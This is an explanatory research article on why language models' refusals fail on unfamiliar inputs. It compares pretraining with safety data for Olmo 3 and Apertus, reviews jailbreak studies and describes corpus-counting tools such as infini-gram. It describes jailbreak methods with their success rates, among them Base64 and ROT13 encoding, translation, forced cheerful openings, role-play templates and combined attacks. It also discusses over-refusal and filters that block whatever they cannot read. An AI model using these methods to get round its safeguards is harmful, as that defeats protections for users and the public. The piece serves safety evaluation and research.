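# Novelty relative to pretraining data and novelty relative to safety training data

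## How a model learns abilities and refusals from different data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages that use different data. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict text that comes mostly from the web. Later, safety training uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A prompt can therefore be new relative to the pretraining text or relative to the safety training examples. Researchers have used the difference between these two kinds of novelty to explain why a model may refuse a request in one form and answer it in another.

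A model can refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 200 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for testing chat models. Each request asks directly for help with something dangerous, such as making an illegal drug. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave unsafe answers 13.7 percent of the time when the requests were translated into 60 other languages.

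Neuwinger and colleagues cut the harmful phrase out of each request, translated the remaining frame, and filled the gap again in the target language, so a translated request closely resembles the English one but may differ in its harmful item as well as its language. A language model judged the responses, although two judges from another model family agreed on the direction of the main results in a sample of 5,000 responses. Bad translation probably explains little, because safety experts who spoke 11 of the languages rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness in a small study.

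The translated request asks for a harm that the model reliably refuses in English, but it may be new because of its language. That language might be rare in the text that gave the model its abilities, rare among the examples that taught it to refuse, or both. Finding out which requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret. The Allen Institute publishes its data for every stage of training, and its model page, *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, links the model to two public collections, Dolma 3 for pretraining and Dolci for later training.

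### The stages of training

Models read and write text as tokens, which are text fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so developers measure training data in tokens. A common English word is often a single token, but a rare word may take several, so a trillion tokens of English is somewhat less than a trillion words.

During pretraining, the model receives a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the sum of −log p(next token | all tokens before it) over the whole corpus. Nobody labels passages as good or bad. The model learns whatever helps with prediction, including French grammar, the layout of a spreadsheet file and the chemistry in a textbook.

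The corpus described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) holds 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76.1 percent of them, academic documents 13.6 percent and computer code 6.9 percent; mathematics pages, research papers and encyclopaedias make up the rest. The web portion began as 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to about 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, from which the team sampled the final mix. The language filter kept only documents that a classifier identified as English. The larger of the two Olmo 3 models, with 32 billion parameters, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens.

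Two shorter stages follow, which also train the model by prediction. Midtraining uses 100 billion tokens of selected web text, mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. The next stage uses long documents to train the model to handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if the text were an exam paper.

Instruction tuning turns a base model into one that responds to requests. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The prediction objective is the same as in pretraining, but usually only the response tokens count towards it. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, this stage uses 2,152,112 prompts covering chat, mathematics, coding, science and the use of software tools.

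The Olmo 3 team mixed safety examples into the data for fine-tuning and preference tuning instead of training on them in a separate stage. The fine-tuning data includes 110,295 safety prompts, or 5.1 percent of the total. Preference tuning includes 26,671 safety prompts out of 259,922, or 10.3 percent. This stage shows the model a chosen and a rejected response to each prompt, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start of the stage. A last round of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and receives a score for each, uses chat, mathematics and code data.

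The Instruct model's training also involved more than its own fine-tuning data. Ettinger and colleagues found that the model performed better when its fine-tuning started from a sibling model. They had already fine-tuned that sibling to reason step by step, using data that included safety prompts. The full training sequence for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, up to preference tuning, is as follows.

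| Stage | Main material | Size | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic documents, code | Up to 5.93 trillion tokens | No separate set |
| Midtraining | Selected web text, mathematics, code, some instructions | 100 billion tokens | No separate set |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 50 billion tokens | No separate set |
| Fine-tuning for reasoning | 2,268,468 prompts with worked reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens | 89,642 |
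| Instruction tuning | 2,152,112 prompts with direct responses | 3.4 billion tokens | 110,295 |
| Preference tuning | 259,922 prompts with paired responses | Token count not reported | 26,671 |

The safety prompts total 226,608, counting a prompt again each time a later stage reuses it. The pretraining mix contains 3.87 billion documents, or about 17,000 for each safety prompt. There are fewer refusals than safety prompts, since a safety set also needs harmless requests with ordinary answers.

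The two kinds of data overlap more than the table shows. About 6 percent of the midtraining tokens are instructions and responses, some of them from the fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier project from the same institute. Olmo 3 also takes its later safety prompts from Tülu 3, so the model was probably trained on some refusals before any stage called safety training. The amounts are too small to matter for most purposes, but anyone who searches a "pretraining" corpus for refusals needs to know which stages it includes.

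Apertus, a fully open model from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, has proportions similar to Olmo 3's. Its pretraining corpus contains 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) list 4,184,087 fine-tuning examples in *Apertus*, of which at most 57,601, or 1.4 percent, come from the two sources that are recognizably about safety. Apertus differs from Olmo 3 in its languages. Its pretraining data includes web text in 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of the data is in languages other than English.

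### Refusal and how researchers count it

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the prompt asks, with or without an explanation and an offer of something safer. Researchers usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse, but they define success differently. Neuwinger and colleagues count a success only when the model complies in an unsafe way. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers to the harmful request, and unclear cases, and did not assess whether the on-topic answers were accurate or useful.

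The unclear group matters a great deal for unusual prompts because a model that cannot read a prompt may reply with nonsense or mistakenly answer a different question. Suppose that a model receives 100 harmful prompts in an odd format, refuses 60, misreads 15 and gives harmful help on 25. Counting every non-refusal gives a rate of 40 percent, while counting only unsafe answers gives 25 percent. Both figures are correct, but comparing them would be a mistake because they measure different things.

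A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so researchers measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The most informative harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues made theirs by replacing the dangerous item in their harmful prompts with an innocent one, keeping the same sentence frames. Such requests are hard to write. Human raters agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones. They often disagreed because a softened request still seemed dangerous, so some of the over-refusal measured with these prompts is probably reasonable caution.

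### Behaviour beyond the training examples

No safety training dataset contains every harmful request that people will type. If a model refuses a request that is absent from its training data, its refusal behaviour has generalized from the training examples to a new input. The new input may differ slightly from those examples, as when an English request is rephrased, or greatly, as when the examples are in English and the request is in Yoruba. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training examples, beyond the ordinary variation among them.

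The long steps are uncertain because a finite set of examples fits more than one rule. If every harmful request in a safety training set is in plain English prose, a model can fit the set perfectly by learning to refuse all harmful requests or only those in plain English prose. Training on the set cannot distinguish between these rules, because they lead to different behavior only on inputs that the set lacks. The same ambiguity causes over-refusal when a model learns a rule that is too broad and refuses harmless requests that share words or phrasing with the harmful examples.

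Abilities have to generalize too, but they are learned from much broader data. A model trained on millions of documents in a language, covering many subjects, can usually answer a new question in that language. Its safety training may include only a few hundred examples in the language, or none, in which case its refusals there depend entirely on what transfers from English.

### Two senses of "new"

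Pretraining novelty is how rare a string, language or format is in the pretraining corpus. Safety-data novelty is how rare it is among the examples that taught the model to refuse. Both depend on the particular model's data, so the same prompt can score differently for two models. For example, the Olmo 3 team filtered Turkish out of its web pages, while the Apertus team kept it.

One kind of novelty also does not determine the other. Romansh, a national language of Switzerland with about 60,000 speakers, is an example. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote about 46,000 Romansh examples for fine-tuning Apertus, so the model has trained on a good deal of it. But the examples they describe are dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling the regional varieties apart, none of which teaches refusal. A harmful request in Romansh may therefore be fairly familiar to Apertus as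 language but new as something to refuse. This is the combination that worries safety researchers, and Wei and colleagues' mismatched-generalization argument holds that refusal breaks down in such cases.

People building safety tests can't see either kind of novelty in a prompt. When they want unfamiliar prompts, they tend to choose ones that look unfamiliar to a person. Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, looks like gibberish to most readers, but it is common on the web in files, emails and programming tutorials, and Wei and colleagues thought it likely that large models learn to read it during pretraining. Testers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. A plain question in Romansh looks ordinary to someone who grew up speaking it, but such text is rare in the pretraining data of a model whose developers kept only English pages.

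Mistakes of this kind distort results in both directions. If the developers have already added a strange-looking format to the safety data, a test in that format mostly measures whether the model retained its safety training, and a good score is weak evidence about formats the developers did not think of. If the format is rare in pretraining, the model may fail to give harmful help only because it cannot read the request, and testers will wrongly attribute that failure to safety training. A harmless task in the same format separates the two explanations, because a model that can summarize a recipe in a given cipher can presumably read a harmful request in it. Checking whether the safety data already covers the format is harder because it requires access to that data, and testers have to guess unless the model is fully open, like Olmo or Apertus.

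## The mismatched-generalization argument, premise by premise

The mismatched-generalization argument of Wei and colleagues has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining covers more kinds of input than safety training.
2. The model can understand and act on some of the inputs that safety training left out.
3. Refusal, as the model learned it from the safety data, extends less far than those abilities.
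4. On some inputs, therefore, the model answers a harmful request without refusing.

Premise 3 does not follow from the other two. Even if every safety example is in plain English, the model may have learned the broader rule of refusing all harmful requests, and counting documents cannot show whether it did.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues distinguish this failure from another, competing objectives. Developers train chat models to continue text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one method they tested, the prompt tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless, so a model trained to be helpful tends to follow it, and refusals seldom follow such an opening in ordinary text. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 22 percent of harmful requests under this method, but only 6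 percent when the required opening was a neutral greeting.

Such a prompt is in plain English, which safety training surely covers. The model has learned to refuse requests of this kind, but another objective outweighs the refusal. In mismatched generalization, the unfamiliar input does not trigger a refusal, so no competing objective is needed.

More varied safety data might close a gap in coverage, but Wei and colleagues concluded that a larger model or dataset would not remove the conflict between competing objectives. They traced that conflict to the training objective itself, which in a common form of reinforcement learning penalizes the model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

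### The 2023 experiment

In April and May 2023, the team tested GPT-4, the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on two sets of harmful requests. The curated set had 32 requests. Half were the examples in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and half came from Anthropic's records of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. For the held-out set, GPT-4 wrote 500 requests. The team removed near-duplicates, which left 338, and then removed those that GPT-4 or Claude answered when asked directly, which left 317. They did not look at this set until they had collected the models' responses.

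They tried 30 methods, including the unaltered request, on the curated set, then ran the three most successful on the held-out set. They labelled every response by hand because many were encoded or garbled. They also tried each method on one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", to check that the model could still respond sensibly.

Base64 was their main example of mismatched generalization. In the full version, both the request and the required reply are in Base64. Other versions encode only the request or only the reply, or send the encoded request with no other instructions. Each cell below gives the percentages of the 32 curated requests that the model answered, refused, and responded to unclearly, in that order.

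| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 / 94 / 3 | 3 / 97 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Request and reply encoded | 34 / 66 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 91 | 38 / 56 / 6 |
| Only the request encoded | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 53 / 47 | 0 / 97 / 3 |
| Only the reply encoded | 6 / 94 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 91 | 3 / 94 / 3 |
| Encoded request, no instructions | 16 / 81 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 3 / 94 / 3 |

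GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests in the full version and only one in plain text, as the argument predicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered almost nothing in Base64, but it also got the harmless question wrong in all four encoded versions. Its rate is low because it can't read or write the encoding, so the result is little evidence about its safety training.

The argument is about unfamiliar requests, but encoding only the request in Base64 had little effect. GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests, and Claude answered none. Most of the effect appeared only when both the request and the reply were encoded. Wei and colleagues judged the encoded request to be more important than the encoded reply, but GPT-4 answered only one more request when the request alone was encoded than when the reply alone was, and Claude answered one fewer.

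An encoded reply may instead work by changing the first words of the reply, which Wei and colleagues suggest steer the model towards or away from refusing. They explain the cheerful opening the same way. If so, even their main example combines an unfamiliar request with a reply format that interferes with refusal. The sample is also small, and 11 successes in 32 are compatible with an underlying rate between about 20 and 52 percent.

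The highest success rates came from methods that combined the two failure modes. The best one paired Base64 with several competing-objectives instructions, and it got GPT-4 to answer 94 percent of the curated requests and Claude to answer 81 percent. On the held-out set, the figures were 93 and 87 percent. For every curated request, at least one method worked on each model. These results show that the models of 2023 were easy to break, but not how much of that weakness came from novelty.

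### Coverage and ability

Premise 1, that pretraining covers more kinds of input than safety training, was an inference in 2023, because OpenAI declined to describe how it had built its datasets. It disclosed that the pretraining data and the alignment data were both mostly in English, and that the main set of prompts for teaching refusals came from real user traffic. It added prompts from red teamers, language models and other datasets, and it collected rankings from people trying to get around the model's restrictions. Any of these sources could have contained Base64.

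Wei and colleagues thought safety training probably left out anything so unnatural, but they acknowledged having only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses and called for open replications. Open models now give the premise firmer support, since safety prompts are a tiny share of Olmo 3's training data. However, that share compares amounts of text, while the premise is about which kinds of text safety training covers.

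The evidence for premise 2, that the model has usable abilities on inputs the safety data left out, was more direct, at least for the abilities themselves. GPT-4 answered the harmless question correctly in all four encoded versions. OpenAI also translated a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects into 26 languages, and GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of them than any earlier model had in English. It did well even in languages with little text online, such as Latvian, Welsh and Swahili. GPT-4 was therefore capable in many languages other than English, the language of most of its alignment data.

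One harmless question is still weak evidence of whether a model can work in a given format. GPT-4 answered it correctly in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, but 62 percent of its responses to harmful ROT13 requests were unclear. Claude got the question wrong in the full Base64 version but gave on-topic answers to 38 percent of the harmful requests in that format. Researchers could use a larger set of harmless tasks to identify which inputs a model can read, then calculate refusal rates for those inputs only. Counts from open corpora could show how familiar each cipher was.

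### How far refusal extends

The argument depends most on premise 3, and the experiment supports only a moderate form of it. GPT-4 refused 21 of the 32 requests in the full Base64 version and 28 when only the request was encoded. In one published example it decoded a question about money laundering, repeated it in English and declined to help. Either refusal carried over to Base64 or the safety data already included some Base64, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which without seeing the data. On a strong reading of premise 3, refusal stops where the safety data stop. These results count against that reading unless the data included Base64. On a weaker reading, refusal falls off faster than ability does. This is consistent with the drop in GPT-4's refusal rate from 94 to 66 percent in a format it could evidently read.

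Claude's results show that refusal training can work against one kind of jailbreak and not another. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Of four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website, three never worked on Claude and the other worked on 9 percent of requests. On GPT-4, three of the four worked on at least half of the requests. The role-play training did not protect Claude against Base64, and it had a drawback, since Claude failed the harmless question about unicorns under two of the role-play prompts.

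The premise can also become circular. If researchers infer from an attack's success that the safety data lacked requests in that form, no result could count against the premise. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) illustrates this risk when it classes rewording harmful requests in the past tense as mismatched generalization. The past tense is common and easy to read, so the classification depends on whether the safety data contain harmful requests phrased that way.

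A fairer test uses safety data that the researchers chose themselves. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, to give short refusals to harmful instructions. The smaller training set had 800 harmful instructions and 2,500 harmless ones, and the larger had 5,000 and 30,000. With either set, the model reliably refused ordinary harmful requests but did poorly against four kinds of disguise: jailbreak templates from the web, a cipher method, the past tense and persuasive appeals. Refusal learned from plain examples did not extend to these disguises, which is consistent with premise 3, although the past tense and persuasive appeals are ordinary prose and so are familiar formats.

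Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model lacked the knowledge to refuse or failed to use it. They sampled up to 128 responses to each prompt and counted only the best one. Attack success fell by an average of 60 percent, and to below 10 percent for the templates and the cipher. They concluded that the model has enough knowledge about safety, but that refusal training fails to bring it out consistently. However, the test is generous, because a model with only a 2 percent chance of refusing on each attempt would refuse at least once in 128 attempts about 92 percent of the time. The result therefore shows only that the model had some chance, possibly a small one, of refusing the disguised prompts.

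Other work varied the safety data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models given the safety data from Tülu 3 with models given another set. Mean vulnerability to a collection of adversarial prompts was 0.49 with the Tülu data and 0.25 with the alternative. The choice of safety data therefore matters a great deal, but the researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, so knowing the data did not let them foresee the effect. The paper's main finding, that models trained with the same recipe fail on different prompts, is a further problem for the argument. These models share the same gaps in coverage, so the gaps cannot fully explain which prompts get through.

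Refusal might also extend less far for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a teacher that performs tasks safely or one that ignores safety. In their mathematical case, the agent must learn a function that maps a task description to the best way of controlling a simple physical system. They measured the function's Lipschitz constant, which is how sharply its output can change when the task changes slightly, because sharply varying functions are harder to learn from examples. Under certain conditions, this constant can be arbitrarily larger for safe control than for control without safety requirements.

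Their experiments, with a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent handling customer records, agreed with the theory. The agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher much less well. Slutzky and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same range of tasks, so narrow coverage cannot explain the difference. If the same holds for refusal, broader safety data would narrow the gap but not close it. It may well not hold, because avoiding obstacles in flight is a more intricate skill than declining a request.

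### Reinforcement learning and combined attacks

Much of the early work on refusal concerned supervised fine-tuning. Some researchers hope that reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own responses instead of giving it examples to copy, teaches something more general. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested this in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and taught to reason about safety before replying. They wrote 70 harmful prompts in seven categories and applied three known attack techniques, separately and together. One technique alone had an attack success rate of 14.3 percent, and all three combined reached 71.4 percent.

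Shida and colleagues add that safety data may include every technique singly and still omit most combinations, since the number of combinations grows exponentially. A prompt could then be novel relative to the safety data even though each technique it uses appears there.

Their evidence for this is modest. The reported rates match the share of categories in which an attack worked, one of seven and five of seven, so the effective sample may be closer to seven than to 70. One pair of techniques did as well as all three together. Some of the techniques also give the model a reason to comply, so they rely on competing objectives as much as on unfamiliar input. The researchers attribute the failures to an overload of the model's reasoning, but they did not measure whether an overload occurred.

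Reinforcement learning looks better in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), where models carry out simulated tasks under limits on what they have permission to do. Safety training reduced profitable violations on 24 new tasks, across different limits and different wordings of the same limit. Training used only a single overall allowance, but the improvement carried over to separate allowances for each account. The model also used wider permissions when the researchers granted them, so it had not simply become more cautious overall. These tests changed the wording and scope of a rule, which may be easier for a model to handle than a new language or cipher, but they show that safety behaviour can follow the meaning of an instruction beyond the forms used in training.

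### A statistical version of the argument

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) state a related argument mathematically. They split a prompt into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, the wording that asks for it. An attacker may change the query but must keep the concept. Many sensible prompts never occur in any corpus, for example an ordinary question with random symbols at the end. Su and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the model still responds meaningfully to such prompts. This assumption plays the role of premise 2 in their argument.

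Their first theorem concerns prompts of the kind found in the pretraining corpus. It bounds the model's expected error on harmful prompts by the training error plus a sampling term, all divided by α, the share of corpus prompts that have a harmful concept. A model that learns its corpus well will therefore reproduce the harmful material in it, although the guarantee weakens as that material becomes rarer.

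The theorem about jailbreaks takes one harmful concept and supposes that the model has n possible responses, of which H are harmful. An attack succeeds if the total probability of the harmful responses reaches a small threshold p. The attacker can reword the query so as to shift the model's output probabilities by a distance of up to ε. The chance that the attacker finds a successful prompt is then at least

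1 − γ(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))), where a ≈ (H − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and γ describes how strongly alignment concentrates the model's behaviour in the safe region that the attacker cannot reach, compared with an even spread over all possible behaviour.

Suppose n is 1,000, only 5 responses are harmful, p is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. If γ is 1, meaning no concentration, the attacker succeeds with probability at least about 0.90. If γ is 10, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues call jailbreaks unavoidable only if alignment has not concentrated the model in an extremely safe area, but creating that concentration is the purpose of alignment.

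The theory does make one part of the original argument more exact. The attacker's chances rise with the ratio of harmful to safe responses. Su and colleagues argue that this ratio will stay high because a web corpus contains a great variety of harmful responses, while human labour limits how many safe ones developers can write. Premise 1 also contrasts large and small data, but the contrast here is in responses, whereas mismatched generalization concerns kinds of input. The formula has no term for how rare a query is in the safety data. It treats a cipher, a foreign language and a manipulative instruction alike, as ways of moving the output by ε, so the theorem cannot separate mismatched generalization from competing objectives.

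Su and colleagues' proposed remedy fits the competing-objectives explanation better than mismatched generalization. It changes the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, the term that Wei and colleagues blamed. For harmful prompts, the penalty now compares the model with the earlier model's responses to a version of the prompt that asks for a safe answer. Average attack success across 11 ways of posing HarmBench requests fell from 42.0 to 37.0 percent, with no change to the range of formats in the safety data.

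### Scale and parity

One conclusion Wei and colleagues drew for developers is that scale alone will not fix mismatched generalization and may make it worse. A larger model learns to read more kinds of input, and its refusals must be extended to cover each new kind. Their evidence is that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in Base64, while GPT-4 could and sometimes answered harmful ones. They expected the pattern to continue and suggested that a successor might follow ROT13 reliably, which would create a new gap in its refusals.

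The contrast is real, but GPT-4 was not more vulnerable overall. The most successful role-play prompt worked on 97 percent of the curated requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 75 percent with GPT-4. The two models may differ in safety training as well as size. Comparisons within a model family are more informative, and *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) finds that vulnerability falls steeply with size in the Llama and Qwen families. Wrapping requests in publicly known templates still multiplied the odds of a successful attack by between 5 and 18 for every model. Larger models were less vulnerable without the templates, so the total risk fell with size even though the templates still worked. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that larger models are more vulnerable to attacks that use a model's internal calculations to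 search for effective text. Neither result isolates formats that only the larger models can read, which is where Wei and colleagues expected the gap to appear.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) provides a partial test of the ROT13 prediction. It describes training the o1 model on the text of OpenAI's safety rules and on reasoning about them before answering. In the main example, o1 receives a ROT13 request for help in evading the police. It decodes the request, an ability that Wei and colleagues foresaw, then compares it with the rules and refuses. But OpenAI chose the example, and the instructions around the request are almost word for word those that Wei and colleagues published in 2023, so the format may no longer have been new to the safety data. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios, which is better evidence for its method than one cipher example.

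The other conclusion is that developers need what Wei and colleagues call safety-capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. The case is clearest for filters, separate programs that screen prompts and replies. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognize a harmful request in it, and human reviewers have the same problem with text they cannot read. Deliberative alignment can count as a way to pursue parity because it uses the model's own reasoning to apply the rules, so any improvement in decoding a request also helps the model judge it.

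Parity may not be necessary. A simple filter could screen inputs for a far more capable model by blocking everything it cannot interpret. Shida and colleagues propose something similar, an extra check on unusually complex prompts. But such a filter would over-refuse, blocking harmless requests from programmers who paste encoded files into a chat and from people who write in languages that the filter's developers did not include.

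## Counting how much of something a model saw in pretraining

Researchers measure pretraining novelty by counting in a corpus. They choose a unit u, which can be a string such as "University of Washington", a format such as Base64 or a language such as Swahili. The count c(u) is the number of times the unit occurs, and the share is

p_pre(u) = c(u) / N,

where N is the size of the corpus in a matching measure, such as tokens for a string or pages for a language. A lower share means greater pretraining novelty. The corresponding share for the safety examples, p_safe, is harder to define.

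### Count and share

A unit can have a higher count in one corpus and a higher share in another. The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models, according to *API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora. It occurs 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline, a collection of filtered web pages, according to the *API Endpoint* documentation for infini-gram mini, a related tool. But DCLM-baseline has 4.34 trillion tokens and RedPajama has 1.39 trillion, so the phrase occurs 0.74 times per million tokens in DCLM-baseline and 1.70 times per million in RedPajama.

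The count is a better guide than the share to whether a model had enough material to learn from. If a language makes up 0.01 percent of a corpus, that is 1.5 billion tokens out of 15 trillion, but only 30 million out of 300 billion. A model could plausibly learn far more of the language from the larger corpus. The share indicates how much a unit influences training relative to the rest of the corpus. Each parameter update is computed from the text in the current batch, so a language with a tiny share has little influence on the parameters that are also used for English.

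The share also depends on how N is measured. The Pile, an older open corpus, has 285.8 billion tokens under a general rule for splitting text into words, but 383.3 billion under Llama 2's tokenizer. Dividing the same count by the larger total gives a share about a quarter lower.

Researchers must also decide which version of a corpus to search. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues collected a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens and built the smaller pretraining mix from it, so a string in the pool may be missing from the mix. If a model trains on its data twice, it trains on each occurrence twice, but c(u) does not reflect this.

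### How infini-gram counts a string

Reading a trillion-token corpus from start to finish for every query would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by sorting the corpus in advance into an index called a suffix array. Each position in a text begins a suffix, which runs from there to the end. The suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, ordered alphabetically by suffix. For the paper's toy text, "aabaca", the list is as follows.

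| Place in the list | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

Each occurrence of a string begins a suffix, and suffixes with the same beginning are next to each other in the list, so the four occurrences of "a" fill places 1 to 4. The program finds the first and last matching places with two binary searches, each of which repeatedly checks the middle of the remaining list and discards the half that cannot contain the answer. The count is the last place minus the first, plus one, here 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. The program can also use the starting positions to retrieve the documents around each occurrence.

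The real index works on tokens instead of letters. Because each step halves the list, a search of RedPajama's 1.39 trillion tokens needs about 41 steps. In practice, the program splits the corpus into parts and searches them in parallel. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and a string of 1,000 tokens takes no longer to count than a string of two.

The index stores two bytes for each token and five bytes for its entry in the suffix array. At seven bytes per token, RedPajama's 1,385,942,948,192 tokens take up about 9.7 terabytes. An ordinary table of all five-token sequences in a corpus of this size would take up 28 terabytes and could not be used to count longer sequences.

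Users can combine strings with AND and OR, for example to find how often a drug's name appears near a refusal phrase. These counts are less reliable than counts of a single string. By default, two strings count as occurring together only if they are within 100 tokens of each other, though users can raise this limit to as much as 1,000. If one of the strings has more than 50,000 matches, the program estimates the total from a random sample of 50,000 documents that contain it. Users can raise that limit to 500,000. With two common words, such as "birds" and "oil" in the documentation's example, sampling can produce a count of zero even though the words occur together.

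Researchers can add or subtract counts from separate indexes, which helps to isolate a stage of training. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the public service has one index of the full training data and another of the pretraining mix alone. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of occurrences in the about 35 billion tokens used in midtraining and later training.

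### Other corpus tools

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of tools with two main functions. The search function uses an index that lists the documents containing each word, so it can report how many documents mention a phrase. That number may be very different from the number of times the phrase occurs. One document in the Pile is an encyclopaedia of more than 28 million tokens, and a technical term could occur thousands of times in it without appearing anywhere else.

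The count function goes through the whole corpus and tallies a property of each document, such as its length, web domain or language. Some tallies, such as counts of every ten-token sequence, have too many possible values to fit in memory, so the program converts each sequence to a short code and counts the codes. Two sequences occasionally get the same code, which merges their counts and can make a rare sequence look common.

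Infini-gram's main drawback is that its indexes are several times larger than the corpora. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44 percent of the size of the text by using an FM-index, a structure from genetics research. The FM-index stores one in every 32 entries of the suffix array, along with a rearranged and compressed copy of the text. The program recovers the missing entries from that copy when it needs them. To count a string, it starts from the last character and narrows the set of matches one character at a time. Short queries take up to 0.4 seconds, and queries of 1,000 characters take 8 seconds on one web crawl and 25 seconds on DCLM-baseline.

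Infini-gram mini matches characters instead of tokens, so a query can begin or end in the middle of a word. Searches are case-sensitive and do not support AND or OR. Its smaller index made it practical to cover raw web crawls, and the public service now holds about 83 terabytes of text.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's response instead of a query. It uses an infini-gram index to find every passage of the response that also occurs word for word in the model's training data. It discards passages that lie inside longer matches, then keeps those with the least common tokens, at most five passages for every 100 tokens in the response. It shows up to ten training documents for each passage. The search takes 4.46 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens.

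OLMoTrace's ten-document cap makes it unsuitable for counting, but the tool can show which stage of training a phrase comes from. For instance, when OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem, one line of its calculation matched a document from the data used after pretraining. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match does not show that the document caused the response.

| Tool | Result | Coverage |
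|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | Exact count of a sequence of tokens | OLMo 2 training data, Dolma 1.7, DCLM-baseline, RedPajama, the Pile, C4 |
| What's In My Big Data? | Number of documents with a phrase, and totals for a whole corpus | Ten English corpora, including C4, the Pile, RedPajama and a large code collection |
| infini-gram mini | Exact count of a sequence of characters | Seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025, DCLM-baseline, the Pile |
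| OLMoTrace | Training documents that share wording with a response | Full training data of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models |

In June 2026, infini-gram's public list had no index for Olmo 3, so anyone who wanted exact counts for it had to download its data and build one. Building an index for RedPajama took Liu, Min and their team about two days on one large machine.

### Counting a language

To measure how much of a corpus is in each language, researchers run a language identifier, a program that guesses a text's language from its letters and words, and count the documents that get each label. They do this because no single search string can find all the text in a language. The usual reference for these counts is Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes regular snapshots of the web. Most large pretraining corpora draw on these snapshots.

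Common Crawl labels the language of its pages with Compact Language Detector 2, which recognizes 160 languages. The program can report up to three languages for a page, but the published language shares count only the first. These are shares of pages, so a page with one sentence counts as much as a page with a whole book.

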